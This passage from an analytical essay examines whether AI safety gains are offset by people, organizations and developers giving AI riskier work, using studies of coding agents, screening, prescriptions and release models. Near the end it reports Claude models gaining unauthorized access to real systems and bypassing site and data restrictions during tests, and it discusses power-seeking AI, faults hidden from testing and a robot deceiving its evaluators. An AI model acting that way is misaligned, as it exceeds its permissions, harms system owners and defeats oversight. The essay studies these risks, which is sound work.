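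These figures cover a single period, so they can't show whether stakes were rising. Even a second measurement could mislead, because the sample counts individual actions. If coding agents started making twice as many small edits per task, the share of irreversible actions would fall even if other agents sent just as many emails to customers.

Anthropic's later study of expertise does follow changes over time, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions devoted to operating software, including deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, while the share devoted to fixing code fell from 33% to 19%. This shift probably made mistakes somewhat more serious, because an error in a live system can affect customers immediately, whereas programmers can usually test a bug fix before releasing it.

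The estimated value of the average session also rose by 27%. The increase was at least 30% within building, operating and fixing software, so it didn't come only from a change in the mix of work. But Anthropic based its estimates on what a freelancer would charge, not on the loss if the work goes wrong. A website and a payroll program might cost the same to write, but an error in the payroll program could do far more damage. If stakes did rise in line with value and the agent's error rate halved, the higher stakes would offset 27% of the safety gain.

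The evidence is less clear on whether programmers take more care when the stakes are higher. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they watched an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. But Wu and colleagues studied 65 developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and found that for most types of action they gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. Both findings can be true, because Salerno and colleagues asked how each person treats different tasks, while Wu and colleagues compared different people. Developers of safety-critical systems may also have other protections, such as extensive testing before anything reaches users.

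How much autonomy a coding agent gets appears to depend more on the programmer than on the type of work. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2%. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained, and some of it may come from individual programmers adjusting to the stakes. Two programmers on the same project may give an agent very different amounts of freedom, so Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions.

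## Organizations choosing which work to hand to AI

Organizations make a bigger choice than a programmer who changes a setting to give an agent more freedom, because they decide which work the AI gets. The central claim about organizations is that as an AI system's measured reliability rises, they give it work with higher delegated stakes, fast enough to cancel some or all of the safety gain. The claim would be false if organizations kept better systems on the same work, or raised the stakes so slowly that almost all of the gain remained.

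### What would show it

To test the claim, researchers would have to track error rates, the damage errors do and the number of tasks in the same organizations, as their AI systems improved. The recruiter experiments held the stakes fixed, and Anthropic's data on coding agents cover how long the agents work alone but not how much damage they do.

The records would also have to cover the people who did the work before. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 10,000 small claims a year and gets 4% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $100. Staff handle 5,000 large claims a year and get 3% wrong, and each mistake costs $340. A new version of the AI gets 2% of the small claims wrong, so the insurer considers giving it the large ones too.

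| | Loss on small claims | Loss on large claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, staff do the large claims | $40,000 | $51,000 | $91,000 |
| New AI, staff do the large claims | $20,000 | $51,000 | $71,000 |
| New AI does both, 2% of large claims wrong | $20,000 | $34,000 | $54,000 |
| New AI does both, 5% of large claims wrong | $20,000 | $85,000 | $105,000 |

In the third row, the AI's mistakes cost $54,000, compared with $40,000 for the old version. The insurer's total losses have still fallen, because the AI makes fewer mistakes on the large claims than the staff did, so it would be wrong to call this backfire based on the AI's mistakes alone. In the last row, total losses have risen and the offset fraction is 1.7. Giving the AI higher-stakes work therefore offsets the gain only if the AI does that work worse than whoever did it before. The insurer may not know which row describes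 its situation, because it measured the 2% error rate on small claims.

Even complete records wouldn't show whether the insurer handed over the large claims because of the lower error rate or because of price or competition. The best evidence would come from an upgrade that reached some offices earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their work, much as American states adopted seat belt laws at different times for political reasons.

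### The case for restraint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 ways organizations use machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these organizations used simple, decades-old statistical methods, although much more complex models were available.

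They consider safety a major reason for restraint, because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospitals did use the tool, however, so the example is also evidence that organizations don't always show restraint.

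Regulators enforce some of the limits, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to enforce others, because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. They accept that this works only if the business pays for the errors, and say that companies have often raced to cut safety in industries where the harm fell on customers or workers, until regulation made the companies pay for it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they also say that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its procedures.

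*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what organizations let AI agents do. It draws on interviews with 20 teams that had built agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners, 86 had an agent in regular use or on trial. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that was in an isolated test environment.

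The teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent that investigates software faults can write a report for engineers but can't change the live system. About half of the agents in the survey served employees of the company that ran them, and interviewees said they started with internal users because errors do less harm and experts are on hand. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations deliberately give up some of what agents can do to keep control of them.

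The survey probably overrepresents teams in the researchers' own networks, and agents have improved since 2025. The number of steps is also only a rough guide to the stakes, since an agent can make a large payment in one step, and 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

A bigger difficulty is that restraint at one point in time doesn't contradict the claim. Practitioners most often named technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority. If they keep agents on simple work because the agents are unreliable, they will probably give more reliable agents harder work. Pan and colleagues suggest instead that human oversight may last as a deliberate design principle. Studying the same 86 teams again after an upgrade would help settle this.

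### The case for expansion

Narayanan and Kapoor write that a system has to prove reliable in less critical work before an organization lets it make consequential decisions. They present this as a safeguard, because a system that took its instructions too literally would fail the early tests. But it also means that organizations raise the stakes as reliability improves. The safeguard protects them only to the extent that success at one level of stakes predicts success at the next.

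Boeing relied on this kind of prediction when it added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The 737 MAX version had important differences, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. After a series of fatal accidents, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. The paper blames business pressure, which might have led Boeing to cut corners even without the subsystem's good record, but that record gave Boeing an argument for doing less checking.

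Experience can mislead an organization even when nobody is under pressure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, used "normalization of deviance" to describe how organizations come to accept a fault that has had no visible consequences so far. If an AI makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 tasks, a department that gives it 1,000 tasks a year has an 82% chance of seeing no serious mistakes in the first year. Its managers may then extend the AI's duties, much as a town builds behind a levee after some years without a flood.

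Competition can also weaken human checks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either people start approving actions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Many of the checks that Pan and colleagues found rely on a person to validate the output, which is the kind of check Narayanan and Kapoor expect to fail.

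In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers advanced AI systems that might try to gain power over people in ways nobody intended. He argues that it will be much harder to build systems that never do this than to build ones that would do it but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway." Organizations are unlikely to use a system that obviously fails, so the dangerous systems in use will mostly be ones that looked safe enough to be useful.

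Testing can raise the proportion of systems with a hidden fault among those that remain. Suppose one system in 50 has a fault that appears only in high-stakes work, and companies test systems on low-stakes work. If the tests reject half of the other systems but none with the hidden fault, about one in 26 of the systems that pass will have it. The tests are still worth doing because they remove many bad systems, but passing them is no evidence that a system lacks this fault.

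In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%, and he stressed that both figures were rough personal estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such catastrophes as speculative and treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. The point about selection holds whoever is right, since Epic's tool had no aims and still looked better in testing than it was in hospitals.

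### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

The best evidence of an organization taking some of AI's benefit as reduced work comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

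The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single radiologist. That means roughly 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a fall of 45%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives a similar figure for the trial, a 44% cut in workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
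| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The screening programme took less care over most mammograms and still found more cancers. However, the rise in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity would have risen to about 78% even if the AI had added 1.4 detections per 1,000 women without reducing the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and the trial did not measure how many of them fell into this group or how many women died.

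Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of harm, because many of them are cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. To calculate an offset fraction, we would also need to know how much AI would reduce these cancers if two radiologists read everyone's scans, and the trial had no such group. If the reduction would have been 20%, for example, then 40% of the possible gain was lost by using single readings.

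Unlike a driver who gradually stops watching the road, the programme decided in advance where to take less care, used a second radiologist where the risk was highest, and measured the results against a control group. It also kept the AI on the same task, so each missed cancer was as serious as before. Results elsewhere look similar. Denmark's programme increased detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens while cutting reading work by about a third, although the comparison was not randomized.

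The trial can't show how radiologists' own skills change over many years. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. It was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop. If the loss of skill is real, hospitals would notice it mainly when the AI was unavailable or wrong.

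### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has given AI more medical authority in steps. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state began letting the company Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A human doctor still had to write the first prescription, and the state excluded painkillers, injectable drugs and ADHD drugs. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions alone, with about 10% checked at random.

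Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician didn't approve, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the time. The 97% figure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if one physician didn't approve it, and the sample was small. Physicians were still checking the AI's work, so these figures don't show how it performs alone.

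In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

In October 2026 Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health that issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI chooses from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

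The sequence only loosely fits the claim that AI gains authority as it proves reliable. Nolla is a different company with a different system, so Doctronic's results are weak evidence of how well Nolla's system will work, and they may not be why Utah approved it. It is also unclear whether the stakes of the delegated decisions have risen. A new prescription is a harder decision than a renewal because it requires a diagnosis, but the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than the wrong decision about a drug for diabetes or depression. Utah gave AI a new kind of decision in an area where mistakes are fairly mild, which is closer to the cautious path that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

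The number of patients at each stage limits what the checks can reveal. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients with no serious mistakes, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of turning up among the first 500. These thresholds may be good enough for acne cream, but a state that used them for drugs that can kill would be risking greater harm on the same amount of evidence. In the later reviews, physicians may also find a bad prescription only after the patient has used the treatment.

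### Twice as many code changes

An organization can lose a safety gain by doing more of the same work with AI, even if none of that work is riskier. Suppose a software firm tells its developers to double their output with AI, and each developer makes twice as many code changes. If the share that the firm later reverts stays at 3%, the number of reverted changes also doubles.

A team that used to make 1,000 changes and revert 30 now makes 2,000 and reverts 60. To keep the total at 30, it would have to halve its revert rate from 3% to 1.5%.

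This isn't risk compensation, because the changes have not become more reliable and there is no safety gain to offset. If AI had halved the failure rate, doubling the number of changes would have cancelled that gain. The extra work may still be worth it, since the firm keeps twice as many changes.

Reverted changes are an imperfect measure of harm. A developer may revert a harmless change because it duplicates someone else's, and a security flaw can stay in the code for years. If reviewers have less time for each change, they may also miss more of the faults that would once have led to a revert.

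An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes a related criticism of *AI as Normal Technology*, that the essay only touches on the risks of scale. Employers have long rejected qualified women and minority applicants, the article points out, but a person had to make each decision. With AI, an employer can repeat the same mistake far more often and much faster. Limits on the stakes of each decision, like those Pan and colleagues found, don't prevent this.

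### Cruise and the visible accident

Fear of a single conspicuous failure may discourage organizations from using AI more than its average performance does. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned. In September 2023, a study found that Cruise's driverless taxis in San Francisco had caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet under it. She was critically injured.

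California withdrew Cruise's licence. General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and abandoned the business about a year later. Lehner and Yeo argue that the accident did not contradict the safety statistics, and that overall safety doesn't seem to have been a major consideration in the decision.

They explain such decisions with a model of a clinic that uses AI to look for cancer. In their illustrative figures, the AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers per 1,000 patients that they would otherwise have missed, and to miss 10 that they would otherwise have found. Patients are better off overall, but the clinic investigates missed cancers, so it traces 80% of the AI's harmful errors and only 1% of its successes. Each missed cancer that the clinic traces to the AI also leads to expensive lawsuits and badly damages the clinic's reputation.

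The clinic scores 0.18 without AI, and the better diagnoses alone would raise its score to 0.40. Once the model includes blame and credit for the AI's part in decisions, the score falls to 0.15, so the clinic is better off without the AI even though the AI improves its patients' diagnoses. The result is sensitive to the model's figures. Lehner and Yeo set the extra penalty for a traced error at 30 points, but the clinic should use the AI if the penalty is below about 26.

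Cruise is a more complicated example than their account suggests. California's regulator suspended the company not only over the accident but also for allegedly misrepresenting safety information. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Cruise had expanded more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had worse safety outcomes, which they think partly explains its failure. A good record on ordinary crashes is also weak evidence about rare and severe ones. Cruise's taxis had killed nobody, but human taxi drivers would probably have killed very few people over the same distance.

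Whichever account is right, the withdrawal shows that organizations can suddenly reduce the stakes as well as raise them. Reducing them isn't necessarily safer, because if the taxis crashed less often than human drivers, some of their passengers went back to a more dangerous form of transport.

Organizations have most reason to fear failures that outsiders can easily trace to the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually link an injury to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms do. An insurer whose AI wrongly rejects a few more claims each week is closer to the social media case, because each customer sees one rejection and can't tell whether a person would have paid.

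## AI developers deciding what to release

Safety research may affect which AI systems developers decide to build and release. If researchers find a way to make AI more reliable, a developer can release the system it had already planned at less risk, or release a more capable one that it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models better at doing what people ask, which may have made companies comfortable releasing more powerful ones.

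If the more capable system could do far more damage, the safety research might leave everyone at greater risk. This worry is mostly about catastrophes that have never happened. There are no accident records to check, as there are for cars, so most of the argument rests on mathematical models.

### How safety work can backfire

The economist Philip Trammell built one of the simplest of these models. Other people first do an amount of safety work, S, and a developer then chooses how capable a system to release, C. The units of C are how much the developer values the capability. The system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the probability of survival is:

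P = exp(−C/S)

More capability lowers P and more safety work raises it. If C is 0, survival is certain.

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It chooses C to maximize P × (C + k). A small increase in capability raises C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers P at a proportional rate of 1/S, so the developer stops where these rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is less than k, even a slightly capable system isn't worth the risk, so the developer releases nothing.

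The table shows the results when k is 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival | If C had stayed at 1 | If C can't usefully exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Five times as much safety work raises the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 59%. If the developer had kept the same system, the chance would have fallen to about 10%, so the offset fraction is about 1.7. The chance of catastrophe rises because doubling S doubles C + k. Since k doesn't change, C more than doubles, and C/S goes up. If k were 0, meaning the developer thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe, C would rise in proportion to S. The chance of survival would be 37% however much safety work anyone did, and the offset fraction would be 1.

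The developer's choice makes sense by its own standards, because its expected value, P × (C + k), rises from 1.2 to 4.1 as S goes from 2 to 10. Like a driver who speeds up, the developer gains something by accepting more danger, but here everyone shares that danger.

The exact figures depend on the formula for survival, which nobody has measured. If the chance of catastrophe were C²/S, for example, the same developer's choices would give survival probabilities of 0.85, 0.81 and 0.77, so safety work would still reduce the chance of survival, but by less.

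The developer may also misjudge how much safety work has achieved. If S is 4 but it believes S is 8, it will choose a capability of 7, and the chance of survival will be 17%, not 47%. Research that corrects this kind of mistake, such as tests that reveal an AI system's dangerous abilities, reduces risk by making the developer more cautious. It is much less likely than other safety research to backfire through risk compensation.

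### Whether developers are holding back

The last column of the table shows why safety work doesn't have to backfire. Suppose a capability above 3 is useless, too expensive or impossible to build. The developer reaches this limit when S is 4. After that it can't offset extra safety with more capability, so all further safety work reduces the risk.

Aviation may have followed this path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so very few people would die in crashes. Making aircraft safe enough to use therefore led to more deaths at first. But once people were flying about as fast and as often as they wanted, further improvements made crashes much rarer.

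In the model, safety work backfires only if the developer is holding back a lot, meaning it would release something much more capable if safety were no concern. Critics have objected that AI developers are already moving about as fast as they can, so better safety techniques can't speed them up much. One way to test this objection is to imagine that all research on making AI safe stopped tomorrow. If developers would carry on at nearly the same pace, fear of accidents isn't what limits them.

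Trammell largely accepts this for the present. He expects restraint to matter more once developers can build systems that could bring enormous benefits but also carry a serious risk of catastrophe, because they would then have much more to gain from taking the risk.

Some AI safety researchers think the danger is closer than that, because people understand AI much less well than cars. They argue that a technique that fixes the visible problems may therefore reduce perceived risk by far more than actual risk, and that while a carmaker with the same misconception would learn from crashes, an AI developer might not recover from its first serious mistake. This is a good reason to expect errors of judgement, but it doesn't show that safety techniques would backfire, because a developer that was never holding back can't take much more risk, however safe it feels.

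Even a developer that holds back needs time to build a more capable system. Until then, risk is lower, so safety work can look successful for a year or two before anyone can tell whether it has backfired.

### Competition between developers

Trammell's developer has no rivals, but Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled several companies competing to build the best AI. According to Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned their model into a web app, each company faces a trade-off between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lets a company build an equally capable system at less risk, or a more capable one at the same risk as before. A company that chooses the safer system may lose to one that chooses the more capable system.

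In this model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. Small improvements may have no effect on risk, because companies use each one to make their systems more capable. Risk begins to fall only when safety becomes so cheap that companies reach a "performance boundary", where making the system more capable would cost too much. Oddly, safety research helps most when companies care little about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary.

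Safety improvements can even increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the companies' chances of winning follow a particular formula. Trammell's model also assumes that improvements work at every level, since doubling S always lets the developer double C without changing the risk. Many real techniques may not work like this. If a technique makes today's models safer but fails on stronger ones, a developer that knows this has no new reason to release a stronger model.

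Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related race in which developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. They find that cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if greater performance makes a system sufficiently harder to keep safe. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and the odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to safety divided by performance to the power 1.5. A developer that doubles the computing power for both then lowers those odds by 16%. Devoting more computing power to safety therefore doesn't guarantee a safer system, though this isn't risk compensation, because cheaper computing is not a safety improvement.

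Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidizing a company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often increases risk. A very large subsidy for one company, however, reduces risk, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety.

### The dangerous valley

Even without competitors, a developer may release a system that is too dangerous, because the developer bears only part of the harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between low and high levels of safety. The developer withholds a very unsafe system out of self-interest, and it releases a very safe one with little harm. In between, the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

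Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a system, and its customers would gain another $1 billion. A serious accident would cost the developer $5 billion and society as a whole $50 billion, including the developer's loss.

| Chance of a serious accident | Expected gain to the developer | Expected gain to society | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$0.25 billion | −$10.5 billion | No |
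| 5% | $0.75 billion | −$0.5 billion | Yes |
| 1% | $0.95 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes |

The developer releases the system if the chance of an accident is below 20%, but society benefits from the release only if the chance is below 4%. Research that cuts the chance from 25% to 5% makes society worse off, because the developer then releases the system, while research that cuts it to 1% makes society better off. The offset fraction doesn't apply to the cut to 5%, because the unreleased system was doing no harm.

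Trammell's model also has a valley if society has more to lose than the developer. If society's k is 10 and the developer's is still 1, society would be better off without the developer's system whenever S is between 1 and about 17. When S is about 17, the developer chooses a capability of about 16, which gives everyone a 39% chance of survival. Society would have chosen a capability of about 7, which gives a 66% chance.

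Guest and colleagues suggest governance that closes the gap between the developer's interests and society's, rather than less safety research. For example, a regulator could license risky systems and refuse the one with a 5% chance of an accident. Under a "windfall clause", developers would give away part of any very large profit, which would leave them less to gain from taking risks. If the developer in the example had to give away 80% of its $1 billion, it would release the system only if the chance of an accident was below 4%, the same limit as society's. They also recommend better protection against theft, because a thief may be willing to use a system that its developer has chosen not to release.

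The discussion so far has assumed that the developer knows how risky its system is. Guest and colleagues treat mistakes about that risk as a separate problem, which they call a false sense of security. They describe a robot in training to grasp objects that learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had grasped the object. A developer that makes this kind of mistake can enter the valley without realizing it. They advise developers to bring in outside auditors and keep the ability to withdraw or restrict a system after release.

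They list four ways safety work could do harm, roughly in order of how much harm they expect, with the false sense of security second and the dangerous valley third. They remain confident that, with precautions, work to make AI do what its developers intend will be very beneficial overall.

### A later and larger failure

Guest and colleagues also point out that a visible failure can be useful. They think Microsoft could have used existing methods to make its Bing chatbot less erratic in 2023, but that it may have been better for the world that it didn't, because the chatbot's behaviour drew attention to a wider problem and did little harm. *AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, develops a similar idea into a much more radical argument. They call the argument surprising and counterintuitive, and present it as a puzzle for people who believe that AI threatens humanity.

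They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Giving her the chalk would be wrong. Likewise, if AI is sure to fail disastrously and keeps becoming more powerful, safety measures that postpone the failure will make it worse.

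The argument assumes that a disastrous AI failure will certainly happen, that it will be worse if AI is more powerful at the time, and that safety measures will delay it until AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They don't apply the argument to measures such as sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

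This argument isn't quite about risk compensation, because it doesn't depend on anyone responding to the safety measure. AI might become more powerful at the same speed with or without the measure. Risk compensation would be involved if safe-looking AI attracted more money and so developed faster, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues also raise.

Their first assumption is the easiest to doubt. If the chance of a disastrous failure is 10% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that one ever happens is about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety can't improve without limit, because it depends on fallible regulators, programmers and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. They may be right, but the yearly risk could still fall to a very low level before it stops improving.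 At one chance in a thousand a year, failure is certain eventually but takes a thousand years on average, which gives people plenty of time to change course.

The argument is also based on the size of the first disaster rather than the average damage per year. Suppose a safety measure reduces the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 1%, so that the first failure comes after 100 years on average instead of 10. If the damage grows in proportion to the delay, the first failure will be ten times as bad, but the average damage per year will be the same. Delay increases the average yearly damage only if the damage grows faster than the delay.

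Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be much bigger, because it will hit the town, but you should obviously save the village anyway. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but doubt that AI is like this. An attack on the village might lead the town to protect itself, and a small AI disaster might likewise lead people to prevent a large one. This reply depends on people learning the right lesson from the small disaster, and elsewhere in the paper Cappelen and colleagues question how much people would learn from one.

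Another possible response is to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could grab one as she fell. They think such measures will eventually fail against very powerful AI, for much the same reasons as other safety measures. Even so, the example shows that their conclusion doesn't cover every kind of safety work. It is strongest against measures that help AI become more powerful without reducing the damage when it fails. The climber could also come down. The equivalent for AI might be a ban on some research, which Cappelen and colleagues mention as a possible consequence of their argument.

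### People in an artificial race

These arguments make assumptions about how people behave when safety and speed conflict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested such behaviour with 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player ahead at the end won 100 points.

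Players who chose Unsafe risked losing all their points if they won or tied. The risk was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. If people compensate for safety, those with a lower maximum should have chosen Unsafe more often.

Fernández Domingos and Han found almost no difference between the 60% and 90% groups in their main comparison, which they had planned in advance. The offset fraction here is about 0, since players with the lower maximum chose Unsafe no more often and so kept the whole advantage. They added the 10% group later. This group seems to have chosen Unsafe more often, but after the first round the difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for other influences.

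The rules help explain why the maximum mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, the risk of losing everything would be only 10%, so the player would expect about 99 points. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, they would expect about 7 points each.

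Players responded more clearly to their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. That effect was only just statistically significant, and in another version it was not significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead did not reduce the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

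Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much less often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. Players also risked only their own points, whereas the developer in the dangerous valley goes ahead because other people would bear most of the harm.

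### What developers have done

The best published evidence on real developers concerns Anthropic, and it gives some support to the critics who think that restraint isn't yet what keeps the risk down. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that nobody intended. In October they thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report.

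In Trammell's terms, survival was likely because C was low, not because S was high. The review's verdict doesn't settle whether safety work would backfire, because it is consistent with two explanations for the low C. If Anthropic was releasing the most capable models it could build, it had little restraint to give up. If it was holding back much stronger models because they seemed too dangerous, better safety techniques might persuade it to release them.

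A developer can also restrain itself by setting thresholds in advance and taking more precautions when a model crosses one. This works only if the developer recognizes when that happens. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

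Anthropic became more cautious after its models misbehaved. In July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, and that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had let them reach the internet. The company blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It announced changes at the end of August.

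More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a software flaw, and getting around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the July incidents and said they had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

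This is risk compensation in reverse, like the extra care Swedish drivers took after the switch to driving on the right. Anthropic gave its models less freedom when they turned out to be less predictable than it had thought. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because the company gave up some realism in its own tests rather than withdrawing a product. In August, between the two sets of disclosures, it had made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. The two decisions are consistent if auto mode is safer than approval by hand, as Anthropic argued. But they also show that a developer can tighten control over its own tests while its customers give the same models more freedom.

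The Swedish drivers' extra care soon wore off, and Anthropic's may too if better monitoring makes live web access seem safe again. The company could then restore its models' earlier access and keep the benefit of the monitoring, or it could let them do more than before the incidents.
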